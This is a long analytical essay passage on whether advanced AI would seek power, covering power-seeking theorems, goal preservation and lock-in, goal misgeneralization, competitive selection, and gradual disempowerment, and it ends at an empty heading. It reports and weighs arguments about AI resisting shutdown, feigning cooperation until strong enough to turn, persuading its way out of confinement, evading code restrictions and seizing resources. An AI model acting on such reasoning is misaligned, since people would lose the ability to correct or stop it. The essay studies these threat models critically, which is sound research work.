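Omohundro also gives a reason to expect agents to have a single consistent goal. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and never being better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to notice such inconsistencies and remove them until it acts as if it is maximising one measure of value. Bostrom is less sure, since an agent that never meets anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to spend resources removing them. Heylighen thinks removing them would be a mistake, because conflicting values keep one another in check and help people adapt to new situations.

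### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. A small decision tree shows the idea. An agent has two choices:

- If it goes left, people switch it off. Call this outcome A.
- If it goes right, it stays on and can then settle permanently on outcome B, C or D.

Suppose the agent ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, with no ties. A comes first in six of the 24 possible rankings, so going left is best under those six and going right is best under the other 18, or three quarters.

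The proof pairs rankings instead of listing them all. If a ranking puts A first, swapping A with B puts B first, so the agent should go right. Each ranking that favours left gives a different ranking that favours right, so right is best for at least half of all rankings. Swapping A with C or with D gives two more rankings that favour right, which brings the share to three quarters. The original theorem guarantees only "at least half", but a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), uses extra swaps like these to prove three quarters for a toy problem in the first paper. The share rises further with more outcomes on the right. The follow-up suggests that perhaps only one in a million goals would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

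The general result is about what Turner and colleagues call power, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, one position has at least as much power as another, for most goals, if the choices it leads to include a copy of all the choices the other leads to. When an agent cares about its average reward over the very long run, most goals also favour moving towards the larger set of possible final outcomes, and being switched off usually leaves only one.

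The theorem is correct, but "most" means most possible goals, and developers don't pick goals at random. If they trained a hundred systems and 95 of them ranked "switch off when asked" first, those 95 would go left. The theorem would still be true, but nobody could use it to predict what those systems would do.

"Power" also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Outcomes B, C and D could be three rooms that a robot might clean. The tree doesn't include other people, so it supports the claim that an agent would avoid being switched off much more directly than the claim that the agent would take over a planet.

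The first theorem also covers only optimal policies, which are perfect plans for a known goal in a known environment. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends these as a reasonable model of "highly intelligent agents" and then extends the work to learned behaviour. The follow-up doesn't require perfect planning, only that changing a system's settings could redirect it from one outcome to another. It shows that most settings would then lead to the larger set of outcomes, but training doesn't pick settings at random either.

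Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as a forecast about trained AI. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward in training strengthens whatever computations came before it. A system trained this way might learn to pursue reward, but it might equally learn other habits and aims that happened to earn reward. In the second case, a theorem about agents that perfectly maximise reward might not describe it.

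### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that showing something would be useful to have doesn't show that intelligent agents will probably pursue it. Bostrom shows the first and infers the second. A billion dollars, for example, would help most people achieve their goals, but most people sensibly don't try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

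Gallow then tests the second claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks whether, when Sia has n options, rationality makes her more likely than one in n to choose a particular kind. He finds that it biases her towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources.

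This fits with Turner's theorem, since both imply that agents tend to keep their options open. But having more resources doesn't always mean having more options. Suppose Sia could seize a power station but would then have to spend all her time defending it. If she left it alone, she could do any of three other things. If we count rankings as before, three quarters of possible goals would favour leaving it alone.

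Some defenders of Bostrom answer that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know it would be small without knowing what the agent wants. That is a fair point about random desires, but people build AI systems to earn money, run laboratories and win competitions, and those goals require resources more reliably than the average random goal. Developers can also train systems to stay within limits and accept being switched off. Counting possible goals can't show whether the need for resources or this training will have the stronger influence on the systems that people build.

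### Goals that give no reason to expand

Some goals seem to give an agent no reason to take over anything. Gallow's example is an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to invent new technology or take over the shop would delay the milk.

Bostrom argues that goals with an upper limit may also be unsafe. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It could keep checking and keep gathering resources for more checks, since each one would make success slightly more likely.

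This depends on the agent losing nothing by checking, as Bostrom says. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check divides that chance by ten but uses resources worth one billionth of the value of success. The seventh check is worth nine billionths and the eighth only nine tenths of one billionth, so the agent stops after seven. A very small loss per check is enough to prevent runaway checking. An agent could also have a goal that counts as fulfilled once it is 99% sure of success. It would then have no reason to do more, though it might still choose a harmful plan that made it 99% sure.

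Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom must explain what promoting a goal means, because his argument assumes that resources "promote" almost any goal. Sharadin considers two accounts, one based on raising the probability of success and the other on how well an action fits the goal, and concludes that neither supports the alarming version of Bostrom's argument.

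Impatience could also limit expansion. Suppose an agent values anything it gets a year from now 1% less than the same thing today. Bostrom argues that such discounting would not make an expanding agent stop, because it reduces the present value of the resources a future probe would use along with the value of the benefit. But the agent uses those resources before it gets the benefit, so a longer wait makes a probe less worthwhile. Armstrong and Sandberg's solar swarm would take 31 years to build, and the agent would still value it at about 73% of its full worth. A trip to a star five light years away at a tenth of the speed of light would take 50 years, which would reduce the value of arriving to about 61%. A probe to the Andromeda galaxy at half the speed of light would take 5 million years, and no physically possible benefit could make up for that wait. So an agent this impatient would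 probably not send probes straight to other galaxies, but it might still take the solar system apart.

Many goals are satiable or impatient and so give an agent no reason to grow endlessly, which weakens the second premise. But a single agent with an unlimited, patient goal could be enough to create the danger, especially if it was the first to gain great power. Whether anyone would build one depends partly on what people want from AI. A business that uses AI to increase its profits, for example, has no obvious point at which it would want the AI to stop.

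### From reasons to action

An agent with a reason to seize resources may still be unable to. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence would be "unrivalled", because it would plan better than anyone else and could be the first to develop new weapons and other technology. Even if its makers kept it on an isolated computer, it might persuade them to let it out. Omohundro similarly suggests that an agent might get around technical restrictions. If it were barred from changing its own code, for example, it might build another program that isn't subject to the rule.

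An agent's good behaviour would not prove that it was safe. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and which cooperates with people while they are useful to it. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had not changed.

Heylighen thinks no agent could carry out such a plan. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to deal with rust, termites, earthquakes, software bugs and nesting birds, as well as every human being. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, metal beams would keep out the termites but would rust. He adds that intelligence brings diminishing returns in areas like crime or the weather, where even a perfect reasoner would not have enough data to predict much.

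These are good reasons to doubt that any AI could be close to all-knowing. But an agent wouldn't need to remove every obstacle, only enough of them to achieve its goal. Whether it could would depend on how far its abilities exceed those of the people and other AI systems that might oppose it, which can't be determined from the arguments about goals. The third premise therefore needs separate evidence about how quickly AI systems improve, what they are allowed to control and how well people can contain them.

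### Could a goal stay fixed for millions of years?

To fill much of the affectable universe, an agent would have to keep its goal for a very long time. Bostrom argues that it would want to, and he compares this to friendship, since someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you isn't your friend. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips has a reason not to start wanting stamps instead if it expects the change to result in fewer paperclips.

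Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal about its own goals, such as wanting its stored measure of value to read zero. It might delete parts of its goal that take up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. Or it might give itself a real desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter attacks. The last exception could be important in a world with many powerful agents, where an agent that others trust or fear might do better than one that kept its original goal intact.

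Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose an agent wants paperclips on Monday and drops that goal for stamps on Tuesday. On Tuesday it no longer wants paperclips, so at no point has it neglected a goal it had at the time.

This seems right if the goal simply lapses, but it is less convincing if the agent can foresee the change. On Monday the agent still wants paperclips, and it expects more of them if it prevents the change than if it allows it. A paperclip maximiser, as LessWrong defines it, would therefore prevent the change if it could. Gallow's result also suggests this, since desire preservation is one of the three biases he finds. But real agents may not fit the definition, and rationality alone may not stop their goals from changing.

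An agent that wants to keep its goal also needs the means to do so. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They use "lock-in" for a state in which a set of values or institutions will last for a very long time and can hardly be changed. Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors have different ideas. Digital minds need not die, and an institution could copy them exactly, restore them from backups, and have many copies check each important decision.

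Majority voting among copies, which could protect a probe's instructions, could also protect a stored goal. Suppose the goal's description takes up a trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. After a million years, about 43% of the bits in a single unrepaired copy would be wrong, which is close to random noise. If machines instead kept seven copies, compared them once a year, and corrected each bit by majority vote, a bit would be lost only if at least four copies of it flipped in the same year. The chance of losing any of the trillion bits in a million years would then be about 1 in 29,000. With nine copies, it would be about 1 in 8 billion.

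These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A design flaw, a war or a deliberate attack could damage all of them at once. Finnveden and colleagues' argument is mainly about an institution so dominant that nobody inside or outside it could overthrow it, except perhaps an alien civilisation. They claim only that lock-in would be technically feasible, not that it is likely.

An agent would have to interpret even a perfect copy of its goal. It might discover that matter isn't what it thought, or have to decide whether a simulated paperclip counts. Different readings of the same text could lead to very different futures. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could preserve the minds that first understood its values and consult them about new cases. This would help, but those minds might have no settled view on a case nobody had imagined.

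The calculation also assumes that the goal is written down separately from everything else the agent knows. Bostrom's argument for goal preservation has the same limit. He says it applies to an AI with a clearly identified top goal but may not apply to humans, who have many competing desires and perhaps no top goal.

### What trained systems show

Today's AI systems are more like humans in this respect. A language model's knowledge and whatever goals it has are spread across the same billions of numbers, with no separate file for the goals, so researchers have to infer them mostly from the model's behaviour.

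An AI's behaviour in training can be a poor guide to what it will do in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles on the way.

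This is a small but real case of inner misalignment. The designers rewarded the AI for getting the coin, but it learned to head for the end of the level because doing so had always earned the same reward. The result fits Turner's point that a trained system need not pursue its reward. But the goal of reaching the end of a level does not extend a million years into the future, so this is not evidence of a goal like the paperclip maximiser's.

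The failure became less common when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, so more varied training can bring an AI's aim closer to the intended one. Variety might also favour broad aims over narrow ones, because training would strengthen a strategy that works on every task far more often than one that works on a single task. Seeking reward is one such broad strategy, and honesty is another if the people or programs grading the AI's work consistently reward it.

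Language models don't yet seem to have one broad aim. Heylighen argues that developers and users select them for pleasing people, sometimes to the point of flattery, rather than for controlling them. He also notes that a model's answers to different prompts can seem to reflect different and even inconsistent values. A system whose aims vary with context is very unlike a paperclip maximiser, and it would be hard to lock in a goal that it doesn't consistently have. But this variation also means that a model that behaves well in every situation its developers have tested may behave differently in one they haven't, such as when it has the power to stop people from switching it off.

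## Competition that removes what it does not reward

An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to protect that goal, but a population of agents has no such safeguard against changes in its mix of values. If some members love music and others care only about growth, the music lovers may become a smaller share of each generation, even though none of them changes their mind. Bostrom explores in *The Future of Human Evolution* how ordinary competition could cause this kind of damage if it continued for long enough.

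### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom argued against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*. People who hold this view expect evolution, including cultural and technological change, to continue in a good direction because it has already led from microbes to minds, science and longer lives.

Bostrom doubts that the record supports this. The progress so far may have been luck. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before producing anyone who could wonder about their origins, everyone who did wonder would live on one of the lucky planets and look back on a long run of success. We therefore can't tell from our own history whether the odds were good. And even if past progress was nearly inevitable, it could still go wrong later, as Bostrom illustrates with two stories.

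The first involves uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a preserved brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. An upload rents an arithmetic module that does sums better than it can, so it stops doing them itself. Later it rents a language module, and then an executive module to make its personal decisions. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more. Rivals that rent modules gradually outcompete an upload that insists on thinking for itself. Bostrom calls the winners "mindless outsourcers" because eventually there may be only modules trading with one another, none of them conscious.

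This story assumes that mental abilities work well when separated, and Bostrom admits that they might not. A mathematics module might need a language module tailored to it, and the most efficient package could be about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect that size, since human minds evolved under the limits of brain tissue, which software doesn't share.

Economists have studied a similar question about companies. A company could buy every service from outsiders, but it keeps many in-house because finding suppliers, bargaining with them and checking their work all cost money. This research goes back to Ronald Coase in 1937. Bostrom mentions it but doesn't apply it. Whether outsourcing would break minds up into separate modules depends largely on how many resources the modules would spend dealing with one another, and nobody knows that yet.

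In the second story, "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers may stay conscious but lose everything they would do for its own sake. People dance, joke, play games and fall in love because such behaviour helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least didn't hinder them much. In a different economy, the way of life that best helps workers survive and multiply might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" that improves some measure of output in the eighth decimal place.

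Bostrom calls the losers in both stories "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing. These agents spend some of their resources on things worth having for their own sake.

### Why the present may be a poor guide

Most people today don't try to have as many descendants as possible. A man who did would donate to as many sperm banks as he could. Bostrom says humans are in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that our desires evolved in one environment and have not yet adapted to the current one. If technology stood still for long enough, he would expect people to evolve a direct desire for children or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture might produce the same result faster. The Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, averaged about nine children per woman.

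Slow reproduction has also helped make people richer, because average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly and would not need to grow up. If their numbers doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, average income would fall by a factor of about 2,000 in the first year. Long before that, most uploads would be too poor to buy the computer time for another copy. The economist Thomas Malthus described this trap, in which population growth uses up every gain in wealth. Bostrom thinks the last two centuries may have been only a temporary escape from it.

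The prediction depends on uploads being free to copy themselves. Some would surely want to, since some people alive now would happily make thousands of copies of themselves. But every copy needs a computer to run on, so whoever controls the supply of computers could limit how many uploads there are.

### Dying out and falling behind

Bostrom distinguishes between losing a competition by dying out and losing it by keeping one's numbers while one's share shrinks, and the difference matters for how people would experience these futures. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 1% a year while their rivals' grows by 2%. After a thousand years, the eudaemonic agents are about 21,000 times richer than when they started but own only about half a percent of the total.

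Nobody in this example ever gets poorer, so there is no obvious time to warn of a problem. But total wealth can't grow forever. Once all the matter and energy within reach have owners, one side can gain only if the other loses something it already has, and the side that falls behind can die out.

Secure property rights would prevent that, and Bostrom accepts that they might confine the damage to resources the eudaemonic agents never owned. He gives three reasons not to rely on the market alone. Powerful rivals might steal, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. The values of the eudaemonic agents or their descendants might change. And although many people might want such agents to exist in the distant future, each person would be tempted to let others pay for it.

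He also gives a reason for hope that doesn't apply to plants and animals. Intelligent agents can form alliances, and future ones might be able to prove they will never break them. If a war over resources broke out, some eudaemonic agents could join the winning side early in return for permanent protection, rather than all of them fighting everyone else.

### The arithmetic of a small advantage

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price discovered, describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. As Mann (2025) explains in *The Price Equation Since Price*, it divides the change into selection and everything else:

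Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its fitness (the number of copies it leaves), Δz is the difference between its copies' average value and its own, and a bar means the population average. The first term, the covariance of w and z divided by average fitness, is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, for whatever reason. The second term is the average of Δz weighted by fitness, and it includes changes due to mutation, learning and changes of mind.

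The equation is true of every population by algebra alone, so it cannot be used to predict anything until someone supplies the numbers. Suppose tireless workers leave 1.001 copies for every copy other workers leave, an advantage of 0.1%, and every copy is identical to its original.

1. Give each tireless worker z = 1 and everyone else z = 0. The average of z is then the tireless workers' share of the population, p.
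2. If other workers leave one copy each, the average number of copies is 1 + 0.001p.
3. The covariance works out as 0.001 × p(1 − p), and the second term is zero because the copies are exact. The share therefore grows by 0.001 × p(1 − p)/(1 + 0.001p) each generation. That is about 0.001 percentage points when p is 1%, and 0.025 when p is 50%.
4. The ratio of tireless workers to others grows by a factor of 1.001 each generation. To get from 1% to 99% of the population, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a factor of 9,801.
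5. The number of generations needed is ln(9,801)/ln(1.001), or about 9,200.

An advantage too small for anyone to notice can therefore transform a population. The change would take humans about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, but uploads that copied themselves once a day would need only 25 years.

The result requires differences that parents pass on to their offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the advantage a heritable trait gives need not itself be heritable. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if being tall no longer helps anyone. But one generation of advantage produces only one generation of change, which would raise the tireless workers' share in the earlier example from 1% to 1.001%.

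The tireless workers can reach 99% only if their advantage lasts. If they did better in 60% of generations and worse by the same amount in the rest, they would need about 46,000 generations to get there. In a population of a few hundred, luck would usually matter more than an advantage this small.

For the tireless workers to take over, copying also has to preserve their trait. Suppose one in 2,000 of their copies takes up the banjo and passes the habit on, and nobody converts the other way. The second term of the equation is then negative, and the tireless workers' share levels off at about 50%. If one in 500 converts, the tireless workers die out. If banjo players became tireless workers instead, the takeover would speed up, which is why Bostrom worries about eudaemonic agents whose values drift.

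Finally, the result occurs only if nobody coordinates to prevent it. A tax that took 0.1% of the tireless workers' copies would cancel their advantage, but a place that imposed it might fall behind places that didn't. Bostrom therefore thinks only a singleton, which would have no outside rivals, could control the process permanently.

### Moloch

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a more general version of the problem in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The title refers to an Allen Ginsberg poem in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for what is wrong with civilisation. According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, Alexander presents many kinds of social trap as races to the bottom.

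In one of his examples, rats live on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members starve. After enough generations, no rat makes art, even though no rat ever opposed it.

Alexander sees the same pattern wherever competitors can give up something they value for an advantage. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest have to copy them or disappear. Once everyone has done this, nobody has an advantage and everyone is worse off. A clothing manufacturer might want to pay its workers better but fear losing customers to cheaper rivals. If competition is intense enough, he argues, the process continues until nobody has anything left to trade away. Milder competition causes waste without reducing everyone to bare survival.

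The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, objects that the essay doesn't adequately separate two problems. In an arms race, both countries would prefer smaller arsenals, so they would benefit from an agreement they could trust. Agreement is much harder if some competitors, which Carlsmith compares to locusts, want only to grow. These competitors lose nothing they care about by racing, so nobody can offer them a better outcome in exchange for slowing down.

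The rats could face either problem. If they all love art, they would all gain from a deal to limit their numbers, and the problem is enforcing it. If the foragers never cared about art, they have no reason to agree to it.

Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. If they were only 95% selfish, it suggests, niceness could win. This argument works well for arms races, where a few people willing to go first or punish cheats can sometimes keep an agreement in place. It is less convincing over many generations of selection. If that small amount of unselfishness puts people at a disadvantage and never helps them or their relatives, it will become rarer too.

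Eudaemonic agents might also win by working as hard as their rivals, saving everything, and enjoying things like music only after the competition has ended. Carlsmith calls the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for others and differ only in how they eventually use the resources.

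If the assumption is right, Bostrom's tireless workers have no lasting advantage over patient music lovers. But Carlsmith gives reasons why the assumption could be wrong. Good agents may refuse to lie or exploit others, may have to protect frail human bodies, or may stop to think whether they are doing the right thing. Agents that postpone music for long enough may also come to value the work for its own sake.

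### An economy that stops needing people

The tireless workers and the rats replace their rivals by leaving more copies of themselves. Companies can also push people out of the economy by making them offers they are happy to accept. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a self-automating economy in which this happens. Critch calls its network of automated companies the "production web".

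In the story, software first helps managers make profitable decisions and later takes over their jobs. Companies that automate faster also negotiate faster, and those in materials, construction and utilities begin trading mostly with one another. Their remaining staff leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers are suffering. Governments struggle to audit the companies, and countries with strict rules fall behind. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Eventually the machines use up or destroy things that people need but the machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

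The ending is the hardest part to believe. The companies' owners need oxygen, so if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, it ought to warn them and help them negotiate with the other companies. One possible reply is that owners would check on their AI less and less often, because a company that waited for human approval would lose business to one that didn't. Each board would want the others to slow down, as in an arms race. But agreements can solve that kind of problem, and the boards would have AI to help them reach one.

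The pressure to abandon people also depends on what share of an economy's resources it takes to keep them alive. Humanity now uses about one part in 8,500 as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. If an economy using all that sunlight could grow faster by only that fraction without supplying people, the Price equation implies that economies without people would need about 78,000 generations to go from 1% to 99%. The true share is much higher, since people also need farmland, clean air and a planet that isn't too hot. It would also be much larger in a smaller economy, so the pressure would be strongest early on.

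In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account of how people might lose their influence. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because these systems can't run without human participation. About 60% of American economic output goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Even dictators need cooperative soldiers, taxpayers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human labour may give people more influence than votes and boycotts, which are more visible, and that people overlook this need because it has never gone away.

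If AI can do the work more cheaply, that protection weakens. Employers pay taxes on human staff and must follow safety rules that don't apply to software. Companies and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which makes AI even harder to do without. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that profit can also spend their money to change laws and public opinion, so a loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others.

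Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome, which resemble Bostrom's two ways of losing. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. Their cultural parallel is Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways have more means than ever to make and share traditional art but are marginal in the countries where they live. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

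### Who would own the machines?

Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that losing wages doesn't mean losing wealth. People own the companies, land and computers, so if AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, they may multiply until those wages barely cover their computer time. The AI systems would then be in a Malthusian trap, but their human owners would be rich. Governments could also tax AI income and give the money to people.

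Davidson expects ownership to become very concentrated. But he thinks the few people who control the leading governments and AI companies would see their own disempowerment coming and agree to prevent it, especially if they had honest AI advisers. He guesses that a future in which AI is reliably aligned and every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

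Kulveit answered in the comments that property is secure only as long as a state enforces it, so this defence relies heavily on the state. He also doubts that formal control guarantees real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power through violence and the threat of it. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. That makes the monarchy a better example of a forced takeover than of a gradual, peaceful loss of power.

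In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi suggests that people could live entirely on income from their assets, even if AI systems never hired them. In his view, AI systems that own property would avoid seizing human assets because doing so might damage capital markets in general.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* quotes several sceptics, including Oliver Habryka, who says that property rights certainly haven't survived changes of this size in the past. Assadi's argument is strongest if AI systems can't easily tell human property from their own. If they can, they could take only from humans and keep trading securely among themselves, as people have often done to groups they excluded from the law.

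Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, every feedback loop makes matters worse and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, and perhaps to cause major conflict before the technology has its full effect, because people act on what they expect. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail.

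Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mostly to explain why it might not work. Jedlička's point is most persuasive about the early stages, when the economy still needs workers and strikes can disrupt it. Davidson thinks people can mostly wait and respond to problems as they appear, since the process would be slow and the evidence would improve. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about where human influence comes from, people would have less and less power to act on that evidence. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz writes that this problem would remain even in a world that had survived the other dangers of AI, and that he knows of no good solution.

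### Would play, minds and kindness survive?

Music and play use up resources, as the argument so far has assumed, but they may also be useful. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is a reliable sign of health. Biologists call this costly signalling. If humour, art and sport signal a quick mind or a strong body, competition might preserve them.

Bostrom offers three answers:

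- Many of nature's most extravagant displays exist to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates.
- There may be cheaper ways to prove one's qualities. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches, and an auditor might one day be able to inspect a mind directly.
- Some signals have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth, and a toad's croak is a signal just as a nightingale's song is.

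The point about auditors is the strongest, because if inspection takes fewer resources than display, competition favours inspection. But this applies only to qualities that an auditor can check. Nobody can inspect an idea that doesn't exist yet, so playfulness might still be the best evidence that a mind will have good ideas. Bostrom claims only that people shouldn't count on signals to preserve what they value, not that signals will disappear.

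Consciousness may be harder to remove than art. Carlsmith suggests that any mind intelligent enough to understand the world and itself might be conscious, even a locust-like agent, though he stresses that nobody knows. But in the outsourcing scenario, tasks go to separate modules, and a module that does arithmetic can work without understanding itself. If consciousness belongs to whole minds, it would survive only where whole minds do better than collections of rented modules. Even workers who remained conscious could spend all their time on drudgery.

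Competition does not always destroy what people value. Selection also produced kindness, and Kulveit and colleagues note that it often supports animals' welfare indirectly, because healthy animals with strong social bonds tend to leave more offspring. Similarly, cultures that badly harmed their own people tended to lose out to their neighbours, which limited how harmful a lasting culture could be.

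But these benefits depended on the animals or people being useful to whatever was spreading. A culture that spreads through AI systems could harm people without reducing its own chances of spreading. Carlsmith similarly argues that cooperation is most useful between partners who can help or hurt each other, and offers less to the weak. Much of animals' care for the helpless goes to their own young, who carry their genes. AI systems would have no such tie to people, so people would have to give them some other lasting reason to care.

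## Whether a race to expand leaves room for anything else

A government could, in principle, limit competition on Earth, but the fastest settlers in interstellar space could outrun anyone who tried to stop them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes what kind of settlers would end up at the front of such an expansion and what they would leave behind.

### Hanson's moving frontier

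In Hanson's model, space is mostly empty but contains scattered "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Most of these never arrive, because they break down or hit dust. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis from a distance, so it goes to whoever gets there first. Colonists can choose how long to stay, how fast and how far to send their seeds, and how much protection to give them. If their descendants tend to make the same choices, selection acts on those choices.

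How fast a lineage spreads depends on how long it stops as well as how fast it flies. Suppose every seed flies ten light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. Careful colonists stay at each oasis for 40 years and launch 1,000 seeds, of which two survive on average. Hasty colonists stay for 30 years and launch 500 seeds, of which one survives on average.

1. The careful lineage advances ten light years every 60 years, and the hasty one does so every 50 years.
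2. After 3,000 years, the careful lineage has travelled 500 light years and the hasty one 600.
3. The careful colonists may be far more numerous by then, but the hasty ones get first choice of the oases ahead.

As long as more than one seed per colony survives, some variant can leave a little sooner or fly a little further without dying out, and its descendants will pull ahead. This continues until each colony at the front has one surviving offspring on average and no other choice would make the lineage faster. If R is the resources a colony has gathered, C is the resources needed for each seed and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive, a colony has one surviving offspring on average when R/(C × A) = 1. In the example, the hasty colonists have enough resources for 500 seeds and need to launch 500, so they have nothing to spare.

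Colonists at the front would spend a lot of resources on tougher seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving the rate of damage raises the chance of survival to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. A seed twice as tough would therefore be worth up to a million times the resources.

Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth, then launch their seeds when growth slows. Those who fall behind chase the front instead of settling down. Colonists leave most starlight and stellar matter alone because large engineering projects take too long to produce benefits, and they miss some oases. Hanson suggests that such a wave might have passed our region long ago without touching the solar system.

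The title can therefore mislead. In Hanson's model, much of the loss comes from nobody staying to use the resources that remain, and he doesn't estimate what share of all resources the race would burn. He also recognises that slower settlers with different preferences might follow and live on the leftovers. If they started from the same place and moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

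### Life on the hardscrapple frontier

In a 2008 chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson applied the model to our descendants a million years from now. He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of those descendants. He expected frontier life to be as tough as life is for most wild animals today, with almost nothing spent on luxuries, but he thought the colonists could still find value and happiness in it.

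Whether the race happens depends on coordination. Expansion would be slow if a strong central government made sure for a million years that all colonists had the same standard personality, one that preferred slow expansion. Hanson thinks the crucial period begins when competitive travel between stars first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped ships after anyone who breaks the rules. As growth slows, that becomes harder. Once enough different colonists are far enough away and moving fast enough, nobody at home can threaten or reward them effectively.

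Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis ahead of the front, but Hanson expects even a moderately developed colony behind it to be able to defend itself, because sending an invasion force between stars would take more resources than the invaders could gain. Long-range weapons might destroy a colony with little effort, but they would not capture its resources.

This defensive advantage could fill the space behind the front with life. If a few colonists stay at an oasis after its seeds leave, they can develop it, settle the deserted oases nearby and keep latecomers out. Hanson writes that such rare exceptions would change these regions from "dead and empty to lively and full". Selection at the front only weakly disfavors leaving colonists behind.

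The pressure to spend everything on expansion could be weak. Suppose a colony's resources are growing by 10% a year when it is due to launch, and it leaves one millionth of them for those who stay. It can make up the loss by launching about five minutes later. If every generation does this and each takes 50 years, the lineage falls about 2,000 light years behind over a journey of ten billion light years. Those who stay could use the oasis for whatever they valued. Hanson says their habits might be somewhat arbitrary, since the race would have done little to shape them.

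### Eudaimonians and Locusts

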